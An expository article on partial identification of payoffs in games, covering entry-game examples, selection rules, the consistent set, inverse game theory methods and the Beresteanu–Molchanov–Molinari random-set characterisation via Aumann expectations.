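# Set-valued identification in games: the consistent set of payoffs and the Beresteanu–Molchanov–Molinari approach

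## What can observed play reveal about payoffs?

Set identification, or partial identification, is the part of econometrics that deals with unknown quantities that the data and the analyst's assumptions narrow down to a set of values instead of a single one. Inferring players' payoffs from observed play is usually a problem of this kind. An observer of the airline industry, for example, can see which carriers serve a route, but not what each carrier earns there or how much a rival's presence costs it. The carriers' choices carry some information about profits, since a carrier that expected to lose money on the route would presumably stay away. *Identification in Models of Oligopoly Entry* (Berry and Tamer, 2013) explains that economists often use models of entry to learn about firms' profits and how the firms compete. But each firm's choice depends on what the others do, and the same payoffs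 can support more than one pattern of play.

*Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions* (Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, 2011) gives a general method for checking whether particular payoffs are compatible with an analyst's observations. The method uses a few standard definitions from game theory.

### Games and equilibria

A finite game in normal form has finitely many players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players choose simultaneously. In a game of complete information, they know one another's payoffs, even though the analyst does not. In the table below, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each cell lists firm 1's payoff first.

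| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Firm 1 enters | 1, 0 | −1, −3 |

A player who picks one action with certainty uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and players compare mixed strategies by their expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium consists of independent strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

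The game in the table has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which one firm enters and the other stays out. It also has a third equilibrium, in which firm 1 enters with probability 1/4 and firm 2 with probability 1/2. Entering then earns firm 1 an average of ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0, the same as staying out. Firm 2 also earns an average of ¾·1 + ¼·(−3) = 0 by entering. Neither firm can do better, so both are willing to randomise. Each firm's probability of entry depends on its rival's payoffs, because that probability must make the rival indifferent between entering and staying out.

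The outcome distribution of an equilibrium gives the probability of each combination of actions. In the mixed equilibrium, both firms stay out with probability 3/8, firm 1 enters alone with probability 1/8, firm 2 enters alone with probability 3/8, and both enter with probability 1/8.

Correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that the players choose independently. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, and who then tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from the action drawn for that player. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, write the condition for two players as follows. Let e(i, j) be the probability that player 1 plays i and player 2 plays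 j, and let G₁(i, j) be player 1's payoff. Then for every pair of actions i and i′,

Σⱼ G₁(i, j) e(i, j) ≥ Σⱼ G₁(i′, j) e(i, j),

and a matching inequality holds for player 2. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, but so do other distributions. In the table, probability 1/3 on each outcome except joint entry is a correlated equilibrium. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria reproduces it, because the only one in which both firms ever stay out is also one in which both sometimes enter.

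### Three equilibria for the same payoffs

The table is one case of a two-firm entry game that econometricians have used to test methods for about two decades. A firm that stays out gets 0. Firm j gets εⱼ if it enters alone and εⱼ + θⱼ if its rival also enters, where θⱼ is negative. The number θⱼ measures how much competition hurts firm j, and the analyst wants to learn the pair θ = (θ₁, θ₂). The payoff shifter εⱼ varies from market to market, and in this game the firms see it but the analyst does not. The table has ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = −4.

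If εⱼ is below 0, firm j stays out whatever its rival does. If εⱼ is above −θⱼ, the firm profits even against a competitor, so it always enters. If εⱼ is between 0 and −θⱼ, it enters only if its rival stays out. When εⱼ falls outside this middle range for at least one firm, that firm's action doesn't depend on its rival's, the other firm responds to it, and the game has one equilibrium, ties aside.

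When both firms' ε values fall inside the range, there are three equilibria: firm 1 enters alone, firm 2 enters alone, or both firms mix. Beresteanu and colleagues build their main example on this region. If firm 1 enters with probability σ₁, firm 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out when ε₂ + σ₁θ₂ = 0, so σ₁ = ε₂/(−θ₂). By the same argument, σ₂ = ε₁/(−θ₁). Each equilibrium has a different outcome distribution, since firm 1 is certain to enter alone in the first, firm 2 is certain to enter alone in the second, and all four outcomes are possible in the third. So even an analyst who knew θ and both values of ε could not work out the probability of each outcome.

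### The selection rule

Habit, or the order in which the firms announced their plans, might determine which equilibrium they play. Whatever determines it is usually called the selection rule, or selection mechanism. Formally, the rule assigns a probability to each equilibrium of the game. These probabilities may depend on the payoff shifters, including those the analyst cannot see, and Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, also let them differ from market to market. Economic theory often gives no guidance on what they should be.

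A model without a selection rule is incomplete, meaning that it is compatible with several rules leading from payoffs and shifters to outcomes. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, distinguished this from incoherence, where no such rule exists. The standard statistical approach of writing down the probability of each outcome and choosing the θ that best fits the data does not work for an incomplete model. If the analyst counts every outcome that could occur in equilibrium, the middle region is counted more than once, and the probabilities add up to more than one.

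For example, suppose that ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that θ₁ and θ₂ lie between −1 and 0, and that the firms play only pure strategies. (*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) analyses an entry game of this form.) Both firms then enter with probability (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂). Suppose also that, over a very large number of markets, both firms enter in 1/4 of them, firm 1 alone in 3/8 and firm 2 alone in 3/8.

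The values θ = (−0.5, −0.5) fit these data. They imply that both firms enter with probability 1/4, that entry by firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium with probability 1/4, and that entry by firm 2 alone is the only equilibrium with probability 1/4. With the remaining probability of 1/4, both single-entrant outcomes are equilibria. If each is played half the time in these cases, each firm enters alone with a total probability of 3/8.

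The parameter values θ = (−0.6, −0.375) fit just as well. Joint entry again has probability 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. Firm 2 alone is the only equilibrium with probability 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375, which already accounts for all the markets where firm 2 enters alone. Firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium with probability 0.15, and the region with two equilibria has probability 0.225. If firm 1 is always the one to enter in that region, it enters alone with total probability 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375, as required. The same data could arise if competition hurts the firms equally and neither is favored in markets with two equilibria, or if competition hurts firm 1 more but firm 1 is always the one to enter in those markets.

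### How earlier work reached a single answer

The parameter θ is point identified when exactly one value is consistent with the data and assumptions. Econometricians long aimed for point identification, and several groups found ways to achieve it in games, but they all had to assume something they could not confirm from the data.

The oldest approach excluded multiple equilibria by imposing a "coherency" condition on models of simultaneous yes-or-no decisions, so that every set of circumstances led to exactly one outcome. Molinari points out in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) that in a two-player game this requires θ₁θ₂ = 0. At least one player's payoffs then can't depend on what the other does, which rules out the mutual interaction the analyst set out to measure.

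Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong objected to this in *Simultaneous Equations Models for Dummy Endogenous Variables* (1984), where they treated a husband's and wife's decisions about paid work as the Nash equilibrium of a game. They kept the interaction and dealt with multiple equilibria by fixing the selection rule. In *Games in Econometrics with Applications to Labor Economics*, Bjorn (1986) gives each equilibrium probability 1/2 when the couple's game has two pure equilibria, and each of the four outcomes probability 1/4 when it has none. Applying the even split to the numbers above leaves only θ = (−0.5, −0.5). Much of that precision comes from the assumed weights rather than from the observed play.

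Bresnahan and Reiss (1990), in *Entry in Monopoly Market*, studied car dealers in isolated markets by focusing on a feature that all the equilibria share. In the two-firm game with pure strategies, the middle region always has exactly one entrant, so the number of entrants is predictable without a selection rule, even though the entrant's identity is not. However, using only the number of entrants discards information about individual firms. In the numerical example, joint entry in a quarter of markets fixes only the product (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂). Getting a single answer, again −0.5 for each firm, requires assuming that competition hurts both equally.

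The approach also requires the analyst to know the sign of each firm's effect on the other. If each firm gains from the other's presence, the middle region has one equilibrium in which both enter and another in which neither does. The approach is also hard to extend to more than two firms. Ciliberto and Tamer describe a market with one large firm and two small ones, where the large firm enters alone in one equilibrium and the two small firms enter together in another. To keep the number of entrants unique, the analyst has to limit how much firms may differ in their effects on one another.

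Steven Berry also relied on the number of entrants in his 1992 work on airlines, with restrictions of this kind on how firms differ. According to Molinari, he also tried two explicit selection rules, one in which the incumbent moves first and one in which the most profitable firm does. His estimates changed with the rule. The same happens in the example, where the data give θ = (−0.6, −0.375) if firm 1 moves first in every market and θ = (−0.375, −0.6) if firm 2 does.

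Tamer's 2003 paper instead leaves the selection rule open and relies on more variation in the data. Suppose that some observed variable, such as a cost, affects firm 1's profit but not firm 2's, and that it ranges over the whole real line. At extreme values firm 1 stays out whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 decides whether to enter without a rival, and the analyst can learn from its choices how its profit depends on its circumstances. The analyst then repeats the exercise with the roles reversed and recovers the interaction effects from the frequency of joint entry. Multiple equilibria therefore do not by themselves rule out point identification. However, real variables seldom take such extreme values, and Ciliberto and Tamer note that the conditions are hard to generalise to larger games.

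### The consistent set

The alternative is to accept that several values of θ may fit and to find all of them. The consistent set contains every value of the payoff parameters that could have produced the observed data under the stated assumptions. For a two-player game with no observed shifters, a candidate θ belongs to it if there is some selection rule λ for which every outcome y = (y₁, y₂) satisfies

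P(y) = ∫ Σ_σ λ(σ; ε) σ₁(y₁) σ₂(y₂) dF(ε).

Here P(y) is the observed frequency of the outcome y, and F is the distribution of the payoff shifters. The sum runs over the game's Nash equilibria σ at θ and ε, and σ₁(y₁)σ₂(y₂) is the probability of y under σ. Beresteanu and colleagues take this definition from Berry and Tamer and extend it to any finite game. The definition is exact but awkward to use, because λ is an unknown function of ε that no finite list of numbers can describe.

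In the numerical example, the consistent set is a short curve of pairs (θ₁, θ₂) with (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂) = 1/4 and θ₁ between −0.6 and −0.375. All the single answers in the previous section lie on it. Point identification is the special case where the set has one member, and an empty set means that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

A description of the consistent set is sharp if it includes all the consistent payoffs and no others. An outer region contains the whole consistent set but may also contain payoffs that the data rule out. Such regions arise when the analyst uses only some of the model's implications. In the example, using only the frequency of joint entry would give a longer curve, with θ₁ running from −0.75 to 0. At one end, θ = (−0.75, 0), firm 1's entry has no effect on firm 2's payoff, so firm 2 would enter every market. But the data show firm 1 alone in 3/8 of them.

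Ciliberto and Tamer proposed more careful restrictions. The frequency of an outcome must be at least the probability that it is the only equilibrium and at most the probability that it is one of the equilibria. With two firms, two actions and pure strategies, these bounds are sharp. With more players or actions, or with mixed strategies, they generally give only an outer region, which can include values outside the consistent set. An outer region can still settle a practical question, such as whether a policy has a non-negative effect, if every value in it gives the same answer. But the extra values weaken predictions. They can also prevent a faulty model from being detected, since an outer region may be non-empty when the consistent set is empty.

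The consistent set has several names. Beresteanu and colleagues call it the "sharp identification region", as does Molinari. "Identified set" is also common, but its meaning varies. *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria* uses it for the parameter values that some selection rule can reconcile with the data, which is the consistent set. Ciliberto and Tamer use it for the values that satisfy their bounds, which may be a larger set. The term "consistent set" comes from Ziani and colleagues, who regard it as a close analogue of the sharp identification region but chose a separate name because their setting is somewhat different. The term "feasible payoff set" also appears.

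### Two kinds of data

The settings differ in what the analyst observes. In most of the econometric literature, the data are outcomes from many markets. Ciliberto and Tamer, for instance, used 2,742 airline routes from the second quarter of 2001 and recorded which carriers served each one. Each market provides one combination of actions and any observed shifters, such as a carrier's presence at the two airports. The unobserved shifters differ across markets, and the selection rule may too. As the number of markets grows, the analyst learns how often each outcome occurs for given observed shifters, but never sees which equilibrium produced any single outcome. If both carriers serve a route, the analyst cannot tell whether entry was certain or the result of two mixed strategies. To infer payoffs from these frequencies, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the unobserved shifters, usually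 one with a known shape and a few unknown parameters that become part of θ.

Ziani and colleagues assume instead that the observer knows the equilibrium distribution itself. They consider several slightly different versions of one two-player game, such as the same game played in different places. In each version, the players repeat the same correlated equilibrium for long enough that the observer learns the probability of every pair of actions. The observer may also know each player's expected payoff, as when two competing firms publish their quarterly revenue, or part of the change in payoffs from one version to the next, such as a tax. The remaining differences between versions can follow any distribution within a known bound.

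Data of this second kind are much harder to obtain, but with them the analyst does not need to know the selection rule. Outcomes pooled across markets mix different equilibria in unknown proportions, which is why λ appears in the formula above. When the analyst observes an equilibrium distribution e, it only has to satisfy the equilibrium inequalities, which are linear in the unknown payoffs for a given e.

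## Which payoffs are consistent with one fully observed equilibrium?

Suppose that two players repeatedly play one fixed game, always using the same equilibrium, and that an observer knows the exact probability of every pair of actions. The observer doesn't need to specify a distribution of payoffs, because they are fixed, or a rule for selecting among equilibria, because the players use only one. Even with such good data on play, the consistent set is large, and it always contains games in which each player's payoff is the same for every pair of actions.

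### Linear conditions on the payoffs

Let a(i, j) be the row player's payoff when that player chooses row i and the opponent chooses column j, and let e(i, j) be the probability of that pair of actions. In this notation, the correlated-equilibrium condition given earlier is, for the row player,

Σⱼ e(i, j) [a(i, j) − a(i′, j)] ≥ 0 for every pair of rows i and i′.

Because the probabilities are known here, every condition is a linear inequality in the payoffs. Game theorists usually work in the other direction, starting from known payoffs and looking for the probabilities.

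If each player has m actions, there are m choices for i and m − 1 alternatives to each, so there are m(m − 1) inequalities per player and 2m(m − 1) in total. With two actions per player, there are 4 inequalities on 8 unknown payoffs, and with ten there are 180 on 200. No inequality involves both players' payoffs, so the observer can analyze each player separately. The payoffs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex cone, so any average of two consistent payoff vectors is consistent, as is any positive multiple of one.

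A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy the same inequalities, but independence simplifies them. If the row player chooses i with probability xᵢ and the column player chooses j with probability yⱼ, then e(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ, and xᵢ factors out of the sum. For a row that the player never uses, the condition reads 0 ≥ 0. For a row that the player does use, it becomes

Σⱼ yⱼ a(i, j) ≥ Σⱼ yⱼ a(i′, j) for every row i′.

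Every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best response, a standard rule that *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) also relies on. If a player uses two rows, both must therefore earn the same payoff. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, therefore split the conditions into equalities for the actions in use and inequalities for the rest. A player who uses k of m actions contributes k − 1 separate equalities and m − k inequalities.

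### A two-by-two example

Take a game with two rows and two columns, and write a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂ for the row player's payoffs. If the players choose row 1 and column 1 for certain, the only condition on these payoffs is

a₁₁ ≥ a₂₁.

The observer learns that row 1 is at least as good as row 2 against column 1, but not how much better it is. The row player's payoffs in column 2 can be anything, because the row player never faces that column.

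Now suppose that the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/3 and column 2 with probability 2/3, and that the row player mixes between the rows. Both rows must earn the same on average, so a₁₁/3 + 2a₁₂/3 = a₂₁/3 + 2a₂₂/3, or

(a₁₁ − a₂₁) + 2(a₁₂ − a₂₂) = 0.

The row player's own probabilities do not appear in the equation, so it is the same whether the row player mixes 50–50 or 99–1. Those proportions are informative only about the column player's payoffs.

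Pure play thus constrains payoffs only by inequalities, while mixed play in a Nash equilibrium constrains them by equalities. The inequality leaves half of the four-dimensional space of row payoffs, whereas the equation leaves a three-dimensional subspace, which has zero volume. But the equation does not determine which row is better against which column, because any payoffs that satisfy it still do when all their signs are reversed.

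The condition on payoffs changes abruptly from an inequality to an equality when a player starts to mix. Suppose the column player always chooses column 1. If the row player always chooses row 1, the payoffs a₁₁ = 1 and a₂₁ = −1 are consistent, but if the row player chooses row 2 even once in a million times, the two payoffs must be equal. Barbara and colleagues build on an example of this kind because an observer with a limited sample can't reliably tell the two situations apart.

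Correlated play is different because a player's recommended action can reveal information about what the opponent will do. In the entry game, consider again the correlated equilibrium that puts probability 1/3 on every outcome except joint entry. When the mediator tells firm 1 to enter, the firm knows that firm 2 is staying out, so its profit from entering alone must satisfy ε₁ ≥ 0. When the mediator tells firm 1 to stay out, firm 2 is equally likely to enter or not, so 2ε₁ + θ₁ ≤ 0, where θ₁ is again the effect of competition. Although firm 1 sometimes enters and sometimes doesn't, the observer gets only these two inequalities. In a Nash equilibrium, the firm would face the same odds in both cases, and the two inequalities would reduce to one equality.

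### Payoffs that play cannot tell apart

If a player's payoff is the same for every outcome, all the payoff differences in the conditions are zero, so the conditions hold whatever the players do. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, note that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational, a point that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had made about single decision-makers in 2000. Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett show that constant games remain consistent with any number of observations of play, from any number of versions of the game.

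Constant games are a special case of games in which each player's payoff depends only on what the opponent does. The player can't change that payoff, so any strategy is a best response. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call such payoffs nonstrategic. Adding them to any other game leaves its equilibria unchanged, because an amount that depends only on column j appears in both a(i, j) and a(i′, j) and cancels from the difference. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number also leaves the equilibria unchanged, since it multiplies both sides of each inequality by the same factor. The factor can differ between the players, so equilibrium play gives no basis for saying that one player has more at stake than the other.

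*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers all rules that transform each payoff separately, according to whose payoff it is and which outcome it belongs to. It shows that the only such rules that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game are positive rescaling and adding amounts that depend on the opponents' actions. Even an observer who saw all of a game's equilibria could not rule out these changes, and seeing only one equilibrium usually leaves much more ambiguity, as with the unrestricted second column in the example.

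The additive part of the ambiguity matters for judging whether the players are doing well. The table shows the effect of subtracting 5 from each player's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the opponent cooperates. The row player's payoff comes first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Only the row player cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
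| Only the column player cooperates | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In both games, defecting is each player's best choice whatever the other does. In the original game, both players would gain if they could agree to cooperate, while in the altered game mutual defection is the best outcome for both. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make its Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. An analyst can learn from play what players gain from changing their own actions, but not what they gain or lose from the actions of others. Determining whether a policy would make the players better off therefore requires another source of information.

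### What normalisations, bounds and payoff data remove

Analysts usually remove part of the ambiguity by convention. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) selects one representative from each group of games that differ only by nonstrategic payoffs. Another option is to set the payoff of one action to zero, as the entry model does when it gives a firm 0 for staying out, whether or not its rival enters. The convention does not affect predicted play, but it becomes a substantive assumption when the analyst uses the payoffs to measure the firms' welfare.

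Even with this convention, the scale of the payoffs is undetermined. In the mixed equilibrium of the earlier entry game, firm 2 enters half the time, so firm 1's indifference requires ε₁ + θ₁/2 = 0. The true values, ε₁ = 1 and θ₁ = −2, satisfy this equation. So do 10 and −20, 0 and 0, and −1 and 2, where firm 1 loses money alone and profits only when its rival is present. Assuming that a rival's entry lowers profit rules out the last two pairs. Setting ε₁ = 1 then leaves only θ₁ = −2, but this makes firm 1's profit from entering alone the unit of measurement. The observer learns that a rival's entry lowers firm 1's profit by twice that amount, but not what either amount is in dollars.

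Other normalisations exclude less than they appear to. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, require a player's payoffs to sum to one, which excludes the zero vector. But it doesn't exclude all constant payoffs, since in the two-by-two game a payoff of 1/4 for every outcome meets the requirement. The requirement also doesn't fix the scale of the payoffs. If some payoffs are consistent and sum to one, the analyst can multiply them all by 100 and subtract 99/4 from each, and the result is still consistent and sums to one.

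Barbara and colleagues restrict all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. This keeps the consistent set bounded, so it makes sense to ask how large it is, but it doesn't exclude the zero game. One can exclude constant games directly by requiring a player's payoff to depend on that player's own action, but this removes very little, because games with tiny payoff differences still qualify.

Data on payoffs narrow the consistent set further. Suppose that in the mixed two-by-two example the observer also learns that the row player earns 1 on average. Both rows must then have an expected payoff of 1, so a₁₁ + 2a₁₂ = 3 and a₂₁ + 2a₂₂ = 3. This rules out the zero game, but the game that always pays 1 still fits, as do the payoffs a₁₁ = 3, a₁₂ = 0, a₂₁ = 0 and a₂₂ = 1.5. Two equations cannot determine four payoffs. Identifying all four requires payoff data from several sufficiently different equilibria,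 which can come from perturbed versions of the game.

Changing the assumption about behaviour can also exclude constant games. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often. In the common logit version, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their expected payoffs divided by a number τ, which measures how noisy the choices are. Suppose that the row player chooses row 1 three times as often as row 2, against the same column probabilities as before. The equation becomes

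(a₁₁ − a₂₁) + 2(a₁₂ − a₂₂) = 3τ log 3 ≈ 3.3τ.

The right side was zero under exact Nash play, so the same data now imply that row 1 is better on average, and constant payoffs no longer fit. If τ is unknown, doubling τ and all the payoffs leaves the equation true, so the data again don't determine the payoffs' scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) analyses this ambiguity and resolves it with a normalisation. Even when τ is known, there is only one equation for four payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) states the general requirement as a rank condition, which holds when the observed strategies give enough independent equations for the number of unknown parameters. A more flexible payoff model has more parameters and is more likely to fail this condition.

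### Rules for choosing one member

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since about 2011, mostly under the name inverse game theory. They often want a single useful answer, so they add a rule for choosing among the consistent payoffs.

Waugh and colleagues wanted to predict behaviour from a few observations. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. Their method measures regret, the most that a player could expect to gain by changing actions according to some fixed plan. A predicted distribution of outcomes is acceptable if, for every possible set of weights, its regret is no higher than that of the observed play. Many distributions usually pass this test, and the method selects the one with maximum entropy, which is roughly the most spread out. It therefore selects a prediction about play,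 not a payoff vector, although the calculation also estimates the weights.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose among four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Estimating the frequency of each outcome did better, but only after about 10,000 observations. The method also predicted play in altered versions of the game, such as one with a new highway, more accurately than a logistic model did. These results are good evidence that the approach predicts well, at least when the features are the right ones, but they don't show that the estimated weights are the true ones, since different weights can lead to the same play. In a longer version of the paper (2013), they write that econometricians mainly want to know the intentions behind behaviour,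 while machine-learning researchers care most about prediction.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers work with the payoffs directly. They use the linear inequalities as constraints in an optimisation problem whose objective selects one consistent payoff vector, and they suggest several objectives. One maximises the entropy of the payoff vector, treating its entries as if they were probabilities. They propose it to avoid constant payoffs in graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on that player and a few neighbours. But entropy is highest when all the entries are equal, and equal entries satisfy every equilibrium condition in these games, so this objective selects constant payoffs.

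Geometric rules avoid this problem. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) chooses the incenter of the cone of consistent parameters, which is the direction at the greatest angle from the cone's boundary. Small errors in the data are then least likely to make the choice inconsistent. In *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022) focus more on designing incentives than on explaining behaviour. When the desired play is pure, they look for the smallest cost matrix that makes each desired action better than its alternatives by a fixed margin.

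In the pure-play example, where the data require only a₁₁ ≥ a₂₁, the incenter has a₁₁ positive, a₂₁ = −a₁₁, and both payoffs in column 2 equal to zero. The smallest payoffs with a fixed margin, without the other restrictions that Yu and colleagues impose, are proportional to these. Both rules therefore imply that the row player would be indifferent between the rows if the opponent switched to column 2, although nothing in the data supports this. In the mixed example, the cone has no interior, so the exact incenter rule does not apply.

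A rule of this kind can be reasonable for prediction or design, but it is a poor basis for claims about what the players want, because its selection criterion fills every gap in the data. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set and leave the choice of a member to whoever uses it, who may have better grounds for choosing.

### When the observer does not see the equilibrium

When the equilibrium is known, the analyst can test candidate payoffs with arithmetic alone, by substituting them into the inequalities and checking each one. Finding consistent payoffs is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Kuleshov and Schrijvers emphasise how unusual this is, given that computing a Nash equilibrium from payoffs is hard even with two players. They extend the result to many games with large numbers of players, provided that a few parameters describe the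 payoffs and the observer knows the structure of the game, such as who affects whom. If the observer also has to work out the structure from a list of possibilities, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

A more basic difficulty arises when the equilibrium isn't observed, because the probabilities are then unknown along with the payoffs, and the conditions contain products of unknowns. Average frequencies from many markets can't replace these probabilities. Suppose firm 1 enters alone in half of all markets and firm 2 enters alone in the other half. Each outcome can be a Nash equilibrium, but no pair of independent strategies produces this average, so a test that treated the average as one Nash equilibrium would reject all candidate payoffs, including the true ones.

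Correlated equilibrium avoids that failure, because any mixture of correlated equilibria of one fixed game is also a correlated equilibrium. But it does not help when payoffs differ between markets. Suppose firm 2 never enters, and firm 1 would earn 1 from entering in half of the markets and −1 in the rest. Firm 1 then enters half the time. An analyst who treats the average as a single equilibrium would conclude that firm 1 is indifferent and so earns 0 from entering, which is wrong in every market.

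The analyst therefore has to start from candidate payoffs rather than from the data, find the equilibria they imply for each value of the payoff shifters, and check whether any rule for selecting among those equilibria could produce the observed frequencies.

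## How does the Beresteanu–Molchanov–Molinari approach describe the consistent set?

Berry and Tamer define a candidate θ as consistent if at least one selection rule makes the model reproduce the observed outcome distribution. Applying this definition directly would require searching through all possible selection rules for every candidate. Beresteanu and colleagues avoid the search by characterising the set of outcome distributions that θ can produce across all selection rules, then checking whether the observed distribution is in that set.

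A game with two possible outcomes can show each step. Two shops are deciding whether to open side by side, and each would attract customers to the other. A shop that stays closed gets 0, a shop that opens alone gets ε, and if both open, each gets ε + θ, where θ is now positive. Both shops have the same ε, which varies uniformly across towns between −0.5 and 0.5, and they use only pure strategies. If ε is above 0, both open. If it is below −θ, neither does. In between, each shop wants to do whatever the other does, so both opening and both staying closed are equilibria.

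For the candidate θ = 0.2, there is a probability of 0.5 that both shops must open, 0.3 that neither can open, and 0.2 that either outcome is possible. Both shops therefore open in between 50% and 70% of towns, depending on the selection rule. The analyst observes the actual share, say 65% or 75%, and wants to know whether θ = 0.2 could have produced it.

### The trouble with searching through selection rules

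In the shop game, a selection rule is a function that gives the probability that both shops open for each ε between −0.2 and 0. An analyst could reduce it to a finite list of numbers by dividing the interval into bands and assuming a constant probability within each, but this only approximates the full range of rules, and the list becomes very long in larger games. With four players, one shifter each and 100 bands per shifter, there are 100 million cells, and the analyst needs a probability for every equilibrium in every cell.

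A nuisance parameter is an unknown that statisticians have to deal with but don't want to learn about. Beresteanu and colleagues describe the selection rule as an infinite-dimensional nuisance parameter, which makes it difficult to compute the consistent set and to draw statistical conclusions from a sample.

The same problem arises outside game theory. In *Set Identification, Moment Restrictions and Inference*, Bontemps and Magnac (2017) describe a general method in which the analyst completes the model in every acceptable way, finds the parameter value that each completion implies, and takes the union of these values. In one of their examples, some households in a survey give only a bracket for their income, and the analyst wants to know how income varies with another variable. The slope is steepest when every household with an above-average value of the other variable is at the top of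 its bracket and every household with a below-average value is at the bottom. The analyst can therefore find the steepest slope by placing one household at a time, without trying every possible combination of placements.

The shortcut also works for the shops. Both shops open most often if they open whenever that is an equilibrium, and least often if they stay closed whenever that is an equilibrium. But in a game with more than two outcomes, the highest and lowest frequencies of each outcome are generally not enough to describe the set of possible distributions. Beresteanu and colleagues used the theory of random sets to describe such sets in several dimensions.

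### From equilibria to sets of outcome distributions

For a given θ, observed shifters x and unobserved shifters ε, the game has a set of Nash equilibria. Because ε is random, so is this set. A random closed set is a rule that assigns a closed set to each state of the world, such that for every compact set K, the event that the random set intersects K has a well-defined probability. Beresteanu and colleagues prove that the set of equilibria is a random closed set if the payoffs are continuous in the shifters. Robert Wilson showed in 1971 that the set of equilibria is finite for almost all finite games.

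The approach then replaces each equilibrium with its outcome distribution, a list of K probabilities if the game has K possible outcomes. The set of all these lists is Q_θ, which depends on x and ε as well as θ.

In the entry game from the first section, with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 and θ = (−2, −4), there are three equilibria. Listing the outcomes in the order neither enters, firm 1 alone, firm 2 alone, both enter, Q_θ contains

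(0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8).

For values of ε at which the game has only one equilibrium, Q_θ has one member.

Molinari explains why the analyst must work with distributions even though only one outcome is observed in each market. If players use only pure strategies, the observed outcome must be one of the predicted equilibria. With mixed strategies, it is a random draw from one of them, and in the entry game a mixed equilibrium can produce any outcome. The model instead restricts how often each outcome occurs.

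Q_θ is generally not convex. In the entry example, the midpoint of the first two members is (0, ½, ½, 0), which no pair of independent strategies can produce.

### Selections and their averages

A selection from Q_θ is a random vector that lies in Q_θ with probability one. In each state of the world, it equals the outcome distribution of one equilibrium. In the shop game, one selection has both shops open whenever ε is above −0.1 and neither open otherwise. Beresteanu and colleagues prove that these selections correspond exactly to the ways of completing the model with a choice of equilibrium.

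The average of a selection over ε is the outcome distribution that an analyst would observe if the players chose equilibria in that way. The Aumann expectation of Q_θ is the set of all these averages:

𝔼(Q_θ | x) = { E(q | x) : q is a selection from Q_θ }.

Let P(y|x) be the list of observed outcome probabilities when the observed shifters equal x. Then θ is consistent exactly when P(y|x) lies in 𝔼(Q_θ | x) for almost every x. This condition restates the definition, but it is useful because the Aumann expectation is convex, even though Q_θ is not.

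In the shop example, for any t between 0 and 0.2, there is a selection in which both shops open exactly when ε is above −t. This happens with probability 0.5 + t. As t goes from 0 to 0.2, the probability takes every value from 0.5 to 0.7, leaving no gaps, even though for each ε the shops either both open or both stay closed.

A similar argument works for any two selections. To get an average with 30% weight on the first and 70% on the second, the analyst can use the first selection for some draws of the shifters and the second for the rest. The draws assigned to the first must account for 30% of each selection's contribution to the probability of every outcome. Aleksei Lyapunov's 1940 theorem guarantees that such a division exists when the shifters have a continuous distribution.

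A law of large numbers for random sets, which Molinari restates, gives another way to see it. The average of several sets contains every point that can be obtained by choosing one point from each set and averaging the chosen points. Averaging two copies of {0, 1} gives {0, 0.5, 1}, and ten copies give {0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1}. As the number of copies grows, the gaps shrink and the average approaches the whole interval [0, 1]. For independent copies of a random set, the limit is the Aumann expectation.

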